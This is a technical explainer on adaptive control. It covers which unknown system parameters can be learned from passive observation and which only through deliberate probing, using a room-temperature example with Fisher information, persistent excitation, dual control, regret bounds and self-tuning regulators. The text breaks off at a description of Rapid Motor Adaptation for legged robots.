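# Parameters learned from passive observation and parameters revealed only by action in adaptive control

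## The agent, the unknown parameters and the sources of its data

Adaptive control is the branch of control theory for systems whose behaviour is not fully known in advance. The controller estimates the unknown quantities while it steers the system, using the same actions for both. Matni, Proutiere and colleagues (2019), in *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again*, trace the early demand for it to aircraft autopilots in the 1950s, which had to compensate for changes in the dynamics with altitude, speed and flight configuration, and to ship steering, where waves disturb the response. An aircraft also gets lighter as it burns fuel, so parameters that are correct at take-off are slightly wrong some hours later.

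The field describes these problems with a handful of terms. The *state* is the set of numbers that describe the system at a given moment, such as an aircraft's speed and pitch. The *action* is what the agent (control theorists usually say "controller") does to the system at that moment. *Noise* is whatever else moves the state, such as gusts of wind. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write the general case as

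x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t)), y(t) = h(x(t), v(t)),

where x is the state, u the action, w the noise, y the sensor reading and v the sensor's own error. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses u from what it has observed. If the policy uses the latest state or sensor reading, so that the effects of past actions shape the next one, the arrangement is *feedback*. A *cost* is a number charged at every step for being away from the target and, usually, for the effort of acting.

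Adaptive control mostly assumes that the designer knows the form of f and lacks only certain numbers in it, although in principle all of f could be unknown. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) calls this view parametric. The unknown numbers are the *parameters*, fixed or slowly changing quantities such as a mass, a friction coefficient or an actuator's strength. Learning then means estimating them accurately.

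### A system with two unknown numbers

The simplest useful example has one state, one action and two parameters:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t) + w(t).

Let x be the difference between a room's temperature and the temperature someone wants, and u the setting of a unit that can heat or cool. The parameter a is the fraction of the difference that remains after one time step if the unit is off. The *input gain* b is how strongly the unit changes the temperature. The effect of draughts and sunshine is w, which has mean zero and variance σ².

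When the unit is off, the equation becomes x(t+1) = a·x(t) + w(t). If a draught pushes the temperature one degree away from the target, on average a degrees of that push remain at the next step. An observer who watches enough draughts can therefore work out a without using the unit. The observer cannot learn b, because b is multiplied by zero. A room with b = 2 and a room with b = −2 produce exactly the same record, however long the observer watches. Without noise, a room that started at x = 0 would stay there, and the observer could not learn a either.

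A beam's stiffness can also stay hidden until the beam is loaded. Under a load F, a beam of stiffness k bends by roughly F/k, so with no load it does not bend, whatever k is (ignoring its own weight). A sound timber beam and one that is rotten inside can look alike until they are loaded. But if gusts make the beam vibrate and the observer has a fast enough sensor, the vibration frequency gives some information about k without any deliberate load, because it depends on the ratio of stiffness to mass. Whether a parameter is hidden therefore depends on the sensor and the disturbances as well as on the agent's actions.

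Tyre grip is harder to learn from ordinary driving. Friction limits a car's braking force to a coefficient μ times its weight, and so limits its deceleration to about μ times 9.8 metres per second squared. Cruising needs only enough force to overcome drag, which is far below the limit on a dry road and usually below it on a slippery one, so the car moves much the same way on both. Hard braking reveals the difference at once, but gentle braking at one metre per second squared shows only that μ is at least about 0.1, which is true of nearly every road a driver will meet.

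Robots often have to act to learn a parameter. *Poke and Strike* (2025) lists friction, mass, weight distribution and restitution (bounciness) as properties that a robot can identify only through active contact, and gives the example of poking a sponge to judge its stiffness before wiping with it. In *Optimal Robotic Velcro Peeling with Force Feedback* (2025), the state of a Velcro strip includes a hidden parameter that the robot can estimate accurately only after certain combinations of actions.

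### Turning data into estimates

*Least squares* is the standard way to estimate a and b from a record of states and actions. It picks the pair that makes the total squared prediction error as small as possible:

(â, b̂) = the (a, b) that minimises Σ [x(s+1) − a·x(s) − b·u(s)]².

Suppose the agent already knows a. A little algebra then gives the error of the estimate of b:

b̂ − b = Σ u(s)·w(s) / Σ u(s)².

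The noise in the numerator tends to cancel over time, while the denominator grows with every action. The typical error is about σ divided by the square root of the total squared action. With σ = 1, a hundred actions of size 1 reduce it to about 0.1. With actions of size 0.1, the same reduction takes ten thousand steps. With no action, the formula is zero divided by zero, and every value of b fits the record equally well.

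If the agent knows b instead, the same formula holds for a, with x in place of u. The agent doesn't have to act to keep the denominator large, because fresh noise keeps the average of x² at or above σ² whatever the agent does. Cassel, Cohen and Koren (2020), in *Logarithmic Regret for Learning Linear Quadratic Regulators Efficiently*, use this fact to show that the error in a shrinks roughly as one over the square root of elapsed time.

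In practice, researchers add a small penalty on large parameter values, which keeps the calculation well defined when data are scarce. But if the agent has never acted, the program still returns an estimate of zero for b, which comes entirely from the penalty. An estimate therefore needs some measure of how much evidence supports it.

*Fisher information* is such a measure. It quantifies how sharply the probability of the data changes when a parameter θ changes:

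I(θ) = E[(∂ log p(x(t+1) | x(t), u(t)) / ∂θ)²],

where E is the average and p is the probability density of the next state. When the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped), the information per step about b comes out as E[u²]/σ², and about a as E[x²]/σ². The first is zero when the agent never acts. The second is always positive.

When both parameters are unknown, the agent also has to tell them apart, and acting is no longer enough. Under the feedback rule u = K·x with a fixed gain K, the system becomes x(t+1) = (a + b·K)·x(t) + w(t), so the data depend on a and b only through the sum a + b·K. With K = −0.5, for example, the pairs a = 0.8, b = 1 and a = 0.55, b = 0.5 both give 0.3. Moving from one pair to the other leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, so the Fisher information in that direction is zero. Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence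 in Degenerate LQR*, call such directions "invisible". The agent can separate the parameters by varying its action in some way that the state does not determine. *Persistent excitation* is the general term for data that keep varying in every direction the estimate needs.

### Acting on estimates

The most common way to choose actions from estimates is *certainty equivalence*: the agent acts as if its current estimate were the truth. As a formula,

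K(â, b̂) = the K that minimises J(K; â, b̂),

where J is the long-run average cost per step that the gain K would have in a system with parameters â and b̂. If the cost is x² alone, the best action cancels the expected next state, so the agent plays u = −(â/b̂)·x. If actions also carry a cost, the best gain is smaller.

The method is simple and often works well, but it ignores uncertainty. An estimate of b = 0.5 from ten observations leads to the same action as one from ten thousand. The actions also depend on the estimates, which in turn depend on earlier actions. Annaswamy and Fradkov say that this makes the combined system strongly nonlinear, and that much of the field has responded by securing stability first, accurate parameters second and optimal performance last.

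The Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum introduced *dual control* in *Dual control theory. I* (1960). In dual control, the agent weighs each action both for its effect on the task and for what it will reveal. Feldbaum formulated the design of a statistically optimal controller of this type in the same paper, and derived the optimal algorithm in general form in *Dual control theory. II* (1960). In *On a class of dual control learning systems* (1964), he described dual control as a combination of "trial actions of a cognitive nature" with "directive ones". Such a trial action is now called a *probe*, a term that includes a small disturbance the agent adds to an otherwise ordinary action.

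Besides Feldbaum, the American mathematicians Richard Bellman and Robert Kalaba were already writing in 1959 about "adaptive" decision processes, in which the designer knows very little about the dynamics. As Matni and colleagues describe it, Bellman enlarged the state to include the probability distribution of the unknown parameters. In the room example, the enlarged state would contain the temperature and the agent's current beliefs about a and b. An action that narrows those beliefs improves later decisions, so an optimiser working on the enlarged state will probe whenever that improvement outweighs the immediate loss in performance, without a separate instruction to probe. However, *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) describes finding the optimal dual controller as computationally intractable in general, so practical methods approximate it.

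Comparing these approaches requires a common scale, and *regret* provides one. It is the extra cost a learner runs up compared with a controller that knew the parameters from the start:

R(T) = Σ [c(t) − J*], summed over T steps,

where c(t) is the cost the learner actually pays at step t and J* is the average cost per step of the best policy. Regret includes both the price of probing and the price of acting on a wrong estimate, so a learner cannot look good by ignoring either. A learner stuck with an inferior policy pays a fixed amount extra at each step, and its regret grows in proportion to T. Good learners do much better, with regret that grows like √T or, in favourable cases, like the square of log T. Over a million steps those are 1,000 and about 190, before constants. Vignola and colleagues point out that luck alone makes R(T) swing by an amount of order √T even under the optimal controller,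 so for the slower growth rate the meaningful quantity is expected regret.

### Three kinds of parameter

The growth rate a learner can reach depends largely on where it gets information about its unknown parameters. A parameter is *passively identifiable* if routine data are enough to determine it. *Routine data* are the observations the current policy produces when the agent takes no action for the sake of gaining information. The parameter a is passively identifiable when the agent knows b. Cassel and colleagues give an algorithm for this case that starts with any safe stabilising policy and then switches to certainty equivalence. It never adds a disturbance of its own, relying instead on the system's noise for all its exploration.

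When the agent instead knows a but not b, it can learn b only by acting. A good policy may already produce the actions it needs. If the best policy is u = K·x with K clearly different from zero, noise moves the state, the change in state changes the action, and the action reveals b. Such a parameter is *revealed by the task's own actions*, meaning that the agent can learn it by performing the task well but not while at rest. However, the agent cannot perform well until it has some idea of b. Cassel and colleagues therefore have it add random noise to its actions during a warm-up, which ends as soon as the estimated gain K is safely away from zero.

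Other parameters are *revealed only by probing*, meaning that they can be learned only from actions that even the best policy for the task would not take. The clearest case is b = 0, where actions have no effect, so the best policy never acts and an agent that follows it can never confirm that b is zero. Cassel and colleagues construct a less extreme version, in which a is about 0.45, the cost is x² + u², and b is a small number whose sign the agent does not know. For a run of a million steps, their construction sets b to about plus or minus 0.016. Because the state decays quickly without control and the actuator is weak, the best action is less than one per cent of the state in size, in a direction that depends on the sign of b. By a rough calculation, a million steps of such actions would separate the two possible signs by only about 0.3 standard deviations, which is close to no evidence.

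These labels depend on the task, the policy, the sensor and the class of models, as well as on the parameter itself. If the cost in the last example were x² alone, with no penalty on action, the best gain would be −a/b, or about 28 in magnitude. The best policy would then act strongly all the time, which would make b easy to learn. The labels also depend on what the agent already knows. An agent that knows one of a and b can learn the other under steady feedback, while an agent that knows neither observes only a + b·K and generally has to probe to separate them. It may not need to separate them, however, because Vignola and colleagues show that when the cost does not penalize action, the undetectable errors scale a and b by the same factor, which leaves the gain −a/b correct. Formal tests for sorting parameters into the three kinds have to account for all these dependencies.

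The timing of the data also matters. An emergency stop reveals how much grip a road has, but the driver needed to know that before braking. *IMBench* (2026), a benchmark for robotic manipulation, includes a milder version of this problem. A robot must place three identical-looking cubes, weighing 50, 100 and 200 grams, in order of weight. It has to lift a cube to move it, and the force on its wrist during the lift reveals the mass, so the task itself supplies the information. But placing a single cube in the wrong zone counts as immediate failure, so the robot has to read that force before it puts the cube down.

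## How to test whether passive data can reveal a parameter

Routine data can reveal a parameter only if a different value would have produced different data. To make this exact, write P(θ, π) for the probability distribution of the whole record of states and actions when the parameters are θ and the agent follows policy π. Two values θ and θ′ are *indistinguishable* under π if

P(θ, π) = P(θ′, π)

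for records of every length. When this holds, more data does not help, and neither does a cleverer statistical method, because any calculation on the record has the same spread of results under θ as under θ′. A parameter is passively identifiable if every other value the agent considers possible gives a different distribution.

Under either distribution, the probability of a record is a product with two factors per time step: the probability that the policy chooses u(t) given what the agent has seen, and the probability of x(t+1) given x(t) and u(t). Only the second factor depends on θ. So if the agent sees the full state, θ and θ′ are indistinguishable exactly when they give the same next-state probabilities at every combination of state and action that the policy reaches.

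Without noise, the distribution shrinks to a single trajectory. For this case, *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments* (2026) collects all the systems that would have produced the observed trajectory, and calls the true system identifiable if it is the only one. With the unit off, a room that starts on target gives a set containing every pair (a, b). If the room starts one degree away, the set contains only pairs with the correct a, but b can be anything, so part of a system can be identifiable even when the whole is not.

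### Dormant changes

The same test applies to a system that changes during operation. A change is *dormant* under a policy if it does not alter the distribution of routine data. Nguyen and Huynh (2026) use this definition in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* for machines whose actuators may weaken unnoticed. They show that a change is dormant if the policy never reaches a state and action at which the changed system behaves differently.

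Suppose an actuator loses strength, so that a command u now has the effect of g·u, with g below 1. If the policy always sets that actuator to zero, its effect is zero before and after the loss, so every record has the same probability as before. For example, if a heater fails in July, the temperature log doesn't change until someone needs heat in November.

Passive data cannot reveal a dormant change, such as a fault in a heater that is switched off. An alarm that monitors prediction errors will go off exactly as often after the change as before it, so lowering its threshold only produces more false alarms. Someone has to switch the heater on to find the fault.

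### Feedback and the information matrix

An agent that acts at every step can have the same problem. Under the feedback rule u = K·x, the data depend on the parameters only through a + b·K. Suppose K = −1 in two rooms, a stable one with a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, and an unstable one, perhaps full of equipment that runs hotter as it warms, with a = 1.4 and b = 1. In both, a + b·K is 0.4, so the records have identical distributions. But if the unit fails, the stable room drifts back towards its target, while in the unstable room the temperature difference grows by 40 per cent per step.

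The two rooms also need different controllers. To minimize x² alone, the best k is a/b, which is 1.8 for the stable room and 1.4 for the unstable one. To minimize x² + u², the standard formula gives about 0.62 and 0.99, respectively.

Fisher information shows the same failure as a singular matrix. With Gaussian noise, one step carries the following information about the pair (a, b), where each inner bracket is a row:

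I = (1/σ²) × [[E[x²], E[x·u]], [E[x·u], E[u²]]].

Putting in u = −k·x turns this into

I = (E[x²]/σ²) × [[1, −k], [−k, k²]].

Multiplying this matrix by the direction (k, 1) gives k − k = 0 in the top row and −k² + k² = 0 in the bottom row. The data therefore carry no information about a change of a and b in that direction. When k = 1, such a change shifts a and b by equal amounts, and adding 0.5 to each turns the stable room into the unstable one.

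Larger systems have more of these directions. Ziemann and Sandberg (2022), in *Regret Lower Bounds for Learning Linear Quadratic Gaussian Systems*, work out the general case, where the state matrix A and input matrix B are completely unknown. Under feedback with gain matrix K, adding any matrix Δ to B and subtracting Δ·K from A leaves the data unchanged. The number of independent directions is the number of states times the number of inputs. A drone model with 12 states and 4 motors has 192 unknown entries in A and B, and 48 such directions.

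To see how much the policy matters, suppose the true room is the stable one, the noise variance is 1 and the record has 10,000 steps. Inverting the total information matrix gives the standard error, or typical error, of each estimate.

| Policy | Error in a | Error in b | Error in a − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit off (u = 0) | 0.004 | undetermined | undetermined |
| Random settings with variance 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
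| Feedback (u = −x) | undetermined | undetermined | 0.009 |
| Feedback plus random settings with variance 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.009 |

With the unit off, E[x²] is 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, so the error in a is 1/√(10,000 × 5.3). The random settings typically move the temperature by only 0.05 degrees per step, compared with 1 degree from the noise, but they make it possible to estimate b, with an error of 0.1. With random settings this small, learning b as accurately as a would take about five million steps.

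Adding the same probe to feedback gives errors of 0.1 in both a and b. When the estimate of a is too high, the estimate of b is too high by about the same amount. Learning a is much harder here than with the unit off, because the agent has to separate the effect of a from that of b.

### Where the two tests disagree

Zero Fisher information and identical distributions usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. Suppose an engineer has a room's temperature log but no record of the unit's settings, which someone chose at random with mean zero and variance s. The settings add b²·s to the variance of each step. The log has the same distribution for b = 0.5 and b = −0.5, even though the Fisher information about b is positive at both values. At b = 0 the information is zero because b² has zero slope there, yet b = 0 and b = 1 produce logs with different variances.

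Fisher information is therefore a local test. A positive value rules out nearby parameter values that give the same data, but not distant ones. A zero at a single point does not prove that other parameter values give the same data. Ziemann and Sandberg avoid this problem by requiring the information to vanish throughout a neighbourhood. In the feedback example, the null direction is the same for every a and b, so rooms whose parameters lie along a line in that direction all give the same data.

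### Persistent excitation

Engineers often check the data directly, without computing probabilities. In the two-parameter room, *persistent excitation* means that there is a window length τ and a positive constant c such that, in every window of τ steps,

E[Σ (p·x(t) + q·u(t))²] ≥ c

for every pair (p, q) with p² + q² = 1. In words, no fixed combination of state and action may stay at zero. Under u = −k·x the combination k·x + u is always zero, so the condition fails in the same direction as the information matrix. This is no coincidence. When a and b are both free and the noise is Gaussian, the matrix behind the condition is the Fisher information multiplied by σ².

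The persistent excitation condition also requires the agent to keep varying its actions over time. An agent that varies them for an hour and then stops has some information about b but gains no more. That may be enough if b is fixed, but if b drifts as the machinery wears, the information slowly goes out of date.

The standard condition asks for too much when the agent already knows most of the system. Chatzikiriakos, Jamieson and Iannelli (2025), in *High Effort, Low Gain*, study an agent with a finite list of candidate models. Let Δa and Δb be the differences between the true parameters and those of another candidate. The two models' predictions of the next state then differ by

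d(t) = Δa·x(t) + Δb·u(t).

Their weaker condition requires only that, for every wrong candidate, the average of E[d(t)²] stays above a positive constant. In one example, a single coefficient is uncertain, either 0.1 or 0.2, and the system has any number of other inputs that drive parts the agent already understands. The agent needs to use only the input relevant to the uncertain coefficient, while the standard condition would require it to vary all of them.

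The same is true in the room example. Suppose the agent knows that a = 0.9 and that b is either 0.5 or 1. Under plain feedback u = −x, the two candidates' predictions differ by 0.5·x, so the data separate them even though the standard condition fails. If the candidates are instead the stable and the unstable room, the difference is −0.5·x + 0.5·x = 0, so the weaker condition fails too.

### Information from noise and information from inputs

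The difference d(t) also shows where the information comes from. Suppose the agent fixes its inputs in advance, so that they do not respond to the noise, and starts at x(0) = 0. Applying the room's equation repeatedly gives x(t) = x_u(t) + x_w(t), where

x_u(t) = Σ a^(t−1−s)·b·u(s) and x_w(t) = Σ a^(t−1−s)·w(s),

with both sums running from s = 0 to t − 1. The first part comes from the inputs and the second from the noise. Now square d(t) and average over the noise. The cross term disappears because x_w has mean zero, which leaves

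E[d(t)²] = (Δa·x_u(t) + Δb·u(t))² + Δa²·E[x_w(t)²].

Chatzikiriakos and colleagues derive the matrix version of this split. The noise-driven term contains Δa but not Δb. Noise therefore provides information about a without any effort from the agent, but provides none about b unless the inputs respond to it.

Noise helps reveal a, but with the unit off, the amount of noise doesn't affect how hard a is to learn. Once the room has settled, the noise-driven term is Δa²·σ²/(1 − a²). How well we can tell models apart depends on the size of this term relative to σ², so σ cancels. For b, however, doubling the standard deviation of the noise doubles the error that a given probe leaves.

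Chatzikiriakos and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the separation an agent needs. For any method that picks the wrong model with probability at most δ, the sum of E[d(t)²]/σ² must reach at least 2·log(1/(2.4·δ)), which is about 7.5 for 99 per cent confidence. If the agent knows a and wants to tell b = 0.5 from b = 1, random settings with variance 0.01 contribute 0.0025 per step, so it needs at least about 3,000 steps. With variance 0.0001 it needs at least about 300,000, and with no probe it never reaches 99 per cent confidence.

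Feedback changes the split, because the action now carries some of the noise. If u = −k·x + e, where e is a random probe, then

E[d(t)²] = (Δa − k·Δb)²·E[x(t)²] + Δb²·E[e(t)²].

The agent's reactions to noise now provide some information about b, but only in combination with a. For the stable and unstable rooms at k = 1, the first term is zero, so only the probe separates them.

### When closed-loop data are enough

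Data from a system under feedback can still be useful. Prediction-error methods, such as least squares, choose the parameters that best predict the next measurement. In *Identification of processes in closed loop*, Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1977) showed that these methods, applied directly, give correct estimates in a number of feedback cases. They wrote that there had been some confusion on this point because certain common methods fail under feedback.

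Changing the controller can make closed-loop data sufficient. If the agent runs the stable room with k = 1 for 5,000 steps and with k = 0.5 for another 5,000, the data give a − b = 0.4 and a − 0.5·b = 0.65, whose only solution is a = 0.9 and b = 0.5. The error in b is about 0.03, smaller than the 0.1 from the random probe in the table. In the unstable room, a − 0.5·b would have been 0.9 instead of 0.65.

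Signals from outside the loop can also help identify b. When occupants change the thermostat setting, the unit responds to something other than the noise. Mathematically, these changes have the same effect as the probe e, although nobody made them to gain information. It may therefore be possible to identify b quite well from a building's ordinary log, provided people adjust the thermostat often enough.

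Sometimes even fixed feedback with no outside signal is enough. Suppose the controller reacts one step late, so that u(t) = −x(t−1). The room then follows

x(t+1) = a·x(t) − b·x(t−1) + w(t).

New noise at each step keeps x(t) from being a fixed multiple of x(t−1), so least squares can separate the two coefficients. After 10,000 steps in the stable room without any probing, the errors in a and b are both about 0.009. *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop* (Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung, 1975) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for identifiability in systems of this kind, with one input, one output and a fixed, linear, noise-free controller.

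Söderström, Ljung and Gustavsson (1975) showed in *On the Accuracy Problem in Identification* that closed-loop experiments can be more accurate than open-loop ones when the variance of the output is limited. In the room example, suppose the variance of the temperature may not exceed 5.5. Without feedback, the noise alone produces a variance of 5.3, so the agent can add random settings with a variance of only 0.18. Feedback with k = 1 cuts the noise-driven variance to 1.2, so the agent can add random settings with a variance of 14.5. After 10,000 steps, the error in b is 0.003 with feedback and 0.024 without it.

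### Dual effect and neutral systems

All of these tests examine what the data from a given policy reveal. Another test is whether the agent's actions affect its later uncertainty. If they do, the control has a *dual effect*, an idea from Feldbaum. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1974), in *Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control*, distinguish passively adaptive policies, which learn from whatever data arrive, from actively adaptive policies, which also plan for what they will learn. Active adaptation requires a dual effect. Control theorists call a system without one *neutral*.

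A room with known a and b and a noisy thermometer is neutral. The agent is unsure of the temperature, but it can subtract the exact effect of its own actions, so no action makes its estimate better or worse. A room with an unknown, constant heat leak h can also be neutral. If x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t) + h + w(t), with a and b known, every step provides information 1/σ² about h whatever the agent does.

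When b is unknown, the control has a dual effect because each step adds u²/σ² to the information about b. It also has a dual effect when a is unknown and b is known. Each step then adds x²/σ² to the information about a, and the agent can increase x² by pushing the temperature away from the target. So a system isn't necessarily neutral when its unknown parameter can be identified passively. The agent will learn a in any case, but it could learn it sooner by acting.

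A related measure takes into account what the agent already believes. If the agent knows a and its belief about b is Gaussian with variance V, the expected information from an action u is ½·log(1 + V·u²/σ²). When V = σ² = 1, this is about 0.35 for u = 1, about 0.005 for u = 0.1 and zero for u = 0. *Generalized Information Gathering Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Palafox, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives a planning cost from quantities of this kind, so that a planner can balance information against its other goals.

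Bar-Shalom and Tse also claimed that, for systems with linear dynamics, certainty equivalence is optimal exactly when there is no dual effect. *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited* (Derpich and Yüksel, 2022) identifies an error in the proof that certainty equivalence implies no dual effect, and gives a counterexample. An agent's actions may therefore affect what it learns even when ignoring uncertainty is optimal.

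### The sensor and the model class

An engineer can sort a parameter into one of the three kinds by running the test with the current policy, then with the best policy for the task, and then with any other policy. If no policy passes, the usual reason is the sensor.

Ziemann and Sandberg give an example of this. In a simplified, one-dimensional form, the agent's action pushes two quantities with the same unknown strength b. Both count towards the cost, but the agent can measure only one of them, through a sensor that reads y = c·(b·u + w) + v, where v is the sensor's own noise. The information about b per step is

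c²·E[u²] / (c²·σ² + σ_v²),

where σ_v² is the variance of v. If c is zero, the information is zero for every action, and no probe of any size will help. If c is 1 and the sensor noise has nine times the variance of the system noise, the agent needs ten times as much data as it would with a perfect sensor.

Knowing the structure of the system can make a parameter learnable from passive data. Suppose the designer knows that a = 1 − ℓ/m and b = 1/m, where the rate of heat loss ℓ is 0.2 and only the heat capacity m is unknown. The stable room has m = 2, and the agent can learn this with the unit off. It estimates a from the draughts, computes m, and gets b with an error of about 0.02 after 10,000 steps. The unstable room is ruled out because it would require a negative rate of heat loss. *Robust adaptive model predictive control with persistent excitation conditions* (2022) proves a similar general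 result. It assumes, among other things, that each allowed parameter value gives a different closed-loop system, and shows that fixed linear feedback is then persistently exciting and the set of possible parameters shrinks to the true one.

But this conclusion depends on the formula b = 1/m, which assumes that the unit delivers its rated power. If the unit may have weakened, then b = g/m with g unknown, and data collected with the unit off contain no information about g. If it has weakened, an agent that keeps using the old formula will report a precise but wrong value of b. All the tests have this limitation, because each one takes the list of possible models as given.

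### Choosing a controller without identifying the model

An agent often needs a good controller more than it needs the parameters. *On Adaptive Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (2018) compares the set of parameter values that give the same closed-loop system under the optimal feedback with the set that share the same optimal feedback. If the first set lies inside the second, the models the agent can't tell apart all have the same optimal feedback, so it doesn't need to distinguish them. Vignola and colleagues define a local version of this condition. They call an invisible direction *harmless* if a small error along it has no second-order effect on the cost of the controller the agent would choose. *Controller identifiability* holds when every invisible direction is harmless, and whether it holds largely determines how fast regret must grow.

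Data informativity theory addresses a similar question for noise-free records. *Controller Identifiability* (2026) describes it as the study of when all the systems consistent with the observations share an optimal controller. Suppose a noise-free room starts at x = 1, the agent plays u = −1.8, and the next state is exactly 0. The pair (a, b) could be (0.9, 0.5), (1.8, 1) or any other pair with a = 1.8·b. If the cost is x² alone, k = 1.8 is the best gain for all of them, so one step is enough to find the best controller. If the cost is x² + u², the best gains for those two pairs are about 0.62 and 1.40, so the same record does not determine the best controller.

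Prior knowledge can supply some of what passive data can't reveal. Vignola and colleagues prove that when the cost function doesn't penalize action, the agent needs to know only the range of B (the directions in which its actions can push the state), not how strongly they push. They illustrate this with a pole balanced on a moving cart, a system with fewer inputs than states.

Data that suffice for one controller may not suffice for another. The record from u = −x, which gives a − b = 0.4, shows that k = 1 keeps both the stable and the unstable room under control. Suppose the owner then wants to save energy by lowering k to 0.3. In the stable room, 75 per cent of a temperature difference would remain after each step, which is slow but acceptable. In the unstable room, the difference would grow by 10 per cent per step, and the agent cannot determine from the old record which room it is in.

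## Learning from routine operation

To learn a passively identifiable parameter, the agent needs a way to update its estimate as data arrive and a way to act safely while the estimate is poor.

### Recursive least squares

Basic least squares refits the whole record each time new data arrive. *Recursive least squares* gets the same answer by correcting the previous estimate, so the agent can discard old data. For a single unknown parameter, it stores the estimate â and a number P that measures how uncertain the estimate is (P times σ² is roughly its variance).

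Take the room again, with b known and a unknown. After each time step the agent does the following:

1. Predict the new temperature difference: x̂ = â·x(t) + b·u(t).
2. Compute the prediction error: e = x(t+1) − x̂.
3. Compute the gain: g = P·x(t) / (λ + P·x(t)²).
4. Update the estimate by adding g·e to â.
5. Update the uncertainty by replacing P with (1 − g·x(t))·P/λ.

The number λ is the *forgetting factor*. With λ = 1, the method weights all past readings equally. Suppose the agent uses this value and starts from â = 0.5 and P = 1, the unit is off, and the room goes from 2 degrees above target to 1.7. The prediction was 1.0, so the error is 0.7. The gain is 0.4, which moves the estimate to 0.78 and cuts P to 0.2. If the next reading is 1.4, the prediction was 1.33, so the error is 0.07. The gain is now 0.22, and the estimate rises by only about 0.02. When several parameters are unknown,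 P becomes a matrix and the steps stay the same.

Without forgetting, P keeps shrinking and the estimate changes very slowly. If someone props a window open after 10,000 steps and a falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the estimate needs about 27,000 further steps with the unit off to get halfway to the new value. A forgetting factor of 0.99 multiplies the weight of every old observation by 0.99 at each step, which gives the method a memory of about 100 steps. The estimate then gets halfway in about 130 steps, but it has a permanent error of about 0.03, compared with 0.004 when the full record is used for 10,000 steps. Forgetting also discards old information when no new information is arriving, which can make the estimate drift.

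### The self-tuning regulator

A *self-tuning regulator* combines an estimator of this kind with certainty equivalence, updating both the estimates and the controller at every step. In *On Self Tuning Regulators* (1973), Karl Johan Åström and Björn Wittenmark analysed one that used least squares and aimed to minimise the variance of the output. They proved that if the estimates converge, the resulting controller is the one an engineer who knew the parameters would have chosen. They found this somewhat surprising because the estimates can still be wrong.

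A small example shows how that can happen. Steady feedback reveals only a + b·K, so suppose the engineer fixes b at a guess β and lets the regulator estimate a alone. The regulator plays u = −(â/β)·x for a while and then refits â to the new data. With plenty of data, the refit gives

new â = a + (1 − b/β)·â.

In the room with a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, a guess of β = 1 is twice the true value of b. Starting from â = 0.9, the refits give 1.35, 1.58 and 1.69, and eventually approach 1.8. At that point â and β are both double the true values of a and b, so their ratio is correct, and so is the gain.

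This works only if the guess β is reasonable. If β has the wrong sign, each refit makes the controller worse and the room becomes unstable. If β is positive but less than half of b, the refits also overshoot by more each time. The cancellation also depends on the cost. With a cost of x² + u², the same procedure settles on a gain of about 0.97, while the best gain is 0.62.

*Minimal Expected Regret in Linear Quadratic Control* (Jedra and Proutiere, 2021) describes algorithms in this tradition as typically adding white noise to the actions so that both A and B remain learnable. If the agent already knows B, it can leave the noise out.

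### An algorithm for a known input gain

The algorithm of Cassel and colleagues for known B and unknown A makes this precise. It needs a stabilising controller K₀ to start with, which may perform poorly as long as it keeps the state from growing without limit. It then works as follows:

1. Play K₀ for a warm-up of τ₀ steps.
2. Subtract the known effect of the actions from the record and estimate A by least squares, with a small penalty on large values.
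3. Compute the best controller for the estimate and play it until the total number of steps is four times what it was at the last estimate. Then go back to step 2.
4. If the state or the controller's gain ever exceeds a preset bound, abandon learning and play K₀ for good.

With a warm-up of 1,000 steps, the agent re-estimates after 1,000, 4,000, 16,000, 64,000 and 256,000 steps, so a run of a million steps needs only five estimates. The error in A shrinks like one over the square root of elapsed time, so it halves from one phase to the next. The extra cost per step is proportional to the square of the error, so it falls to a quarter. Each phase is also four times as long as the one before, so it adds about the same total extra cost, and regret therefore grows slowly in this case.

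Cassel and colleagues set the bounds so that the rule of giving up permanently after one bad reading almost never applies. The probability that the estimates or the state go wrong is at most 1/T², or one in a trillion for a million steps. The rule covers that remaining case, in which a destabilised system could otherwise incur an enormous cost. The proof also uses the bound on the state to control the error of the next estimate.

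Jedra and Proutiere's version is less rigid. It can update the controller at every step, and it returns to the stabilising controller only temporarily. It tracks the running total of the squared state, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps t when the controller is working well. If the total exceeds a threshold that grows slightly faster than t, the stabilising controller takes over until the total drops below a second, lower threshold. The gap between the thresholds prevents rapid switching. Because both thresholds outgrow the normal total, the expected number of steps under the stabilising controller is finite. Unlike the algorithm by Cassel and colleagues, this one doesn't require the length of the run or bounds on A and B in advance.

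Neither algorithm needs probes, because the agent chooses u(t) before w(t) arrives, so no controller can remove the latest noise. Good control slows learning somewhat but can't stop it. After 10,000 steps, the error in a is about 0.01 under a perfect controller, with a + b·K = 0, compared with 0.004 when the unit is off and the temperature varies more.

In systems with many states, the argument requires noise in every direction, which Cassel and colleagues assume. Suppose a building has two rooms that exchange no heat, and draughts reach only the front one. If the back room starts on target, it stays there, and the record contains no information about its own a. If some heat leaks from the front room to the back, the draughts eventually disturb both. So before relying on noise, an engineer has to check where it enters the system and how it spreads.

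### Estimating hidden parameters from recent motion

A legged robot that steps onto ice or picks up a load must adapt within a fraction of a second. Kumar, Fu and colleagues introduced Rapid Motor Adaptation for this problem in *RMA* (2021). They first trained a walking policy in simulation, using 17 numbers that describe the true conditions, including friction, payload and motor strength. One neural network compresses these into eight numbers, which the policy uses to choose its actions. A second network learns to predict the eight numbers from the last half-second of states and actions. On the real robot, where the true conditions are unavailable, the policy uses these predictions instead.

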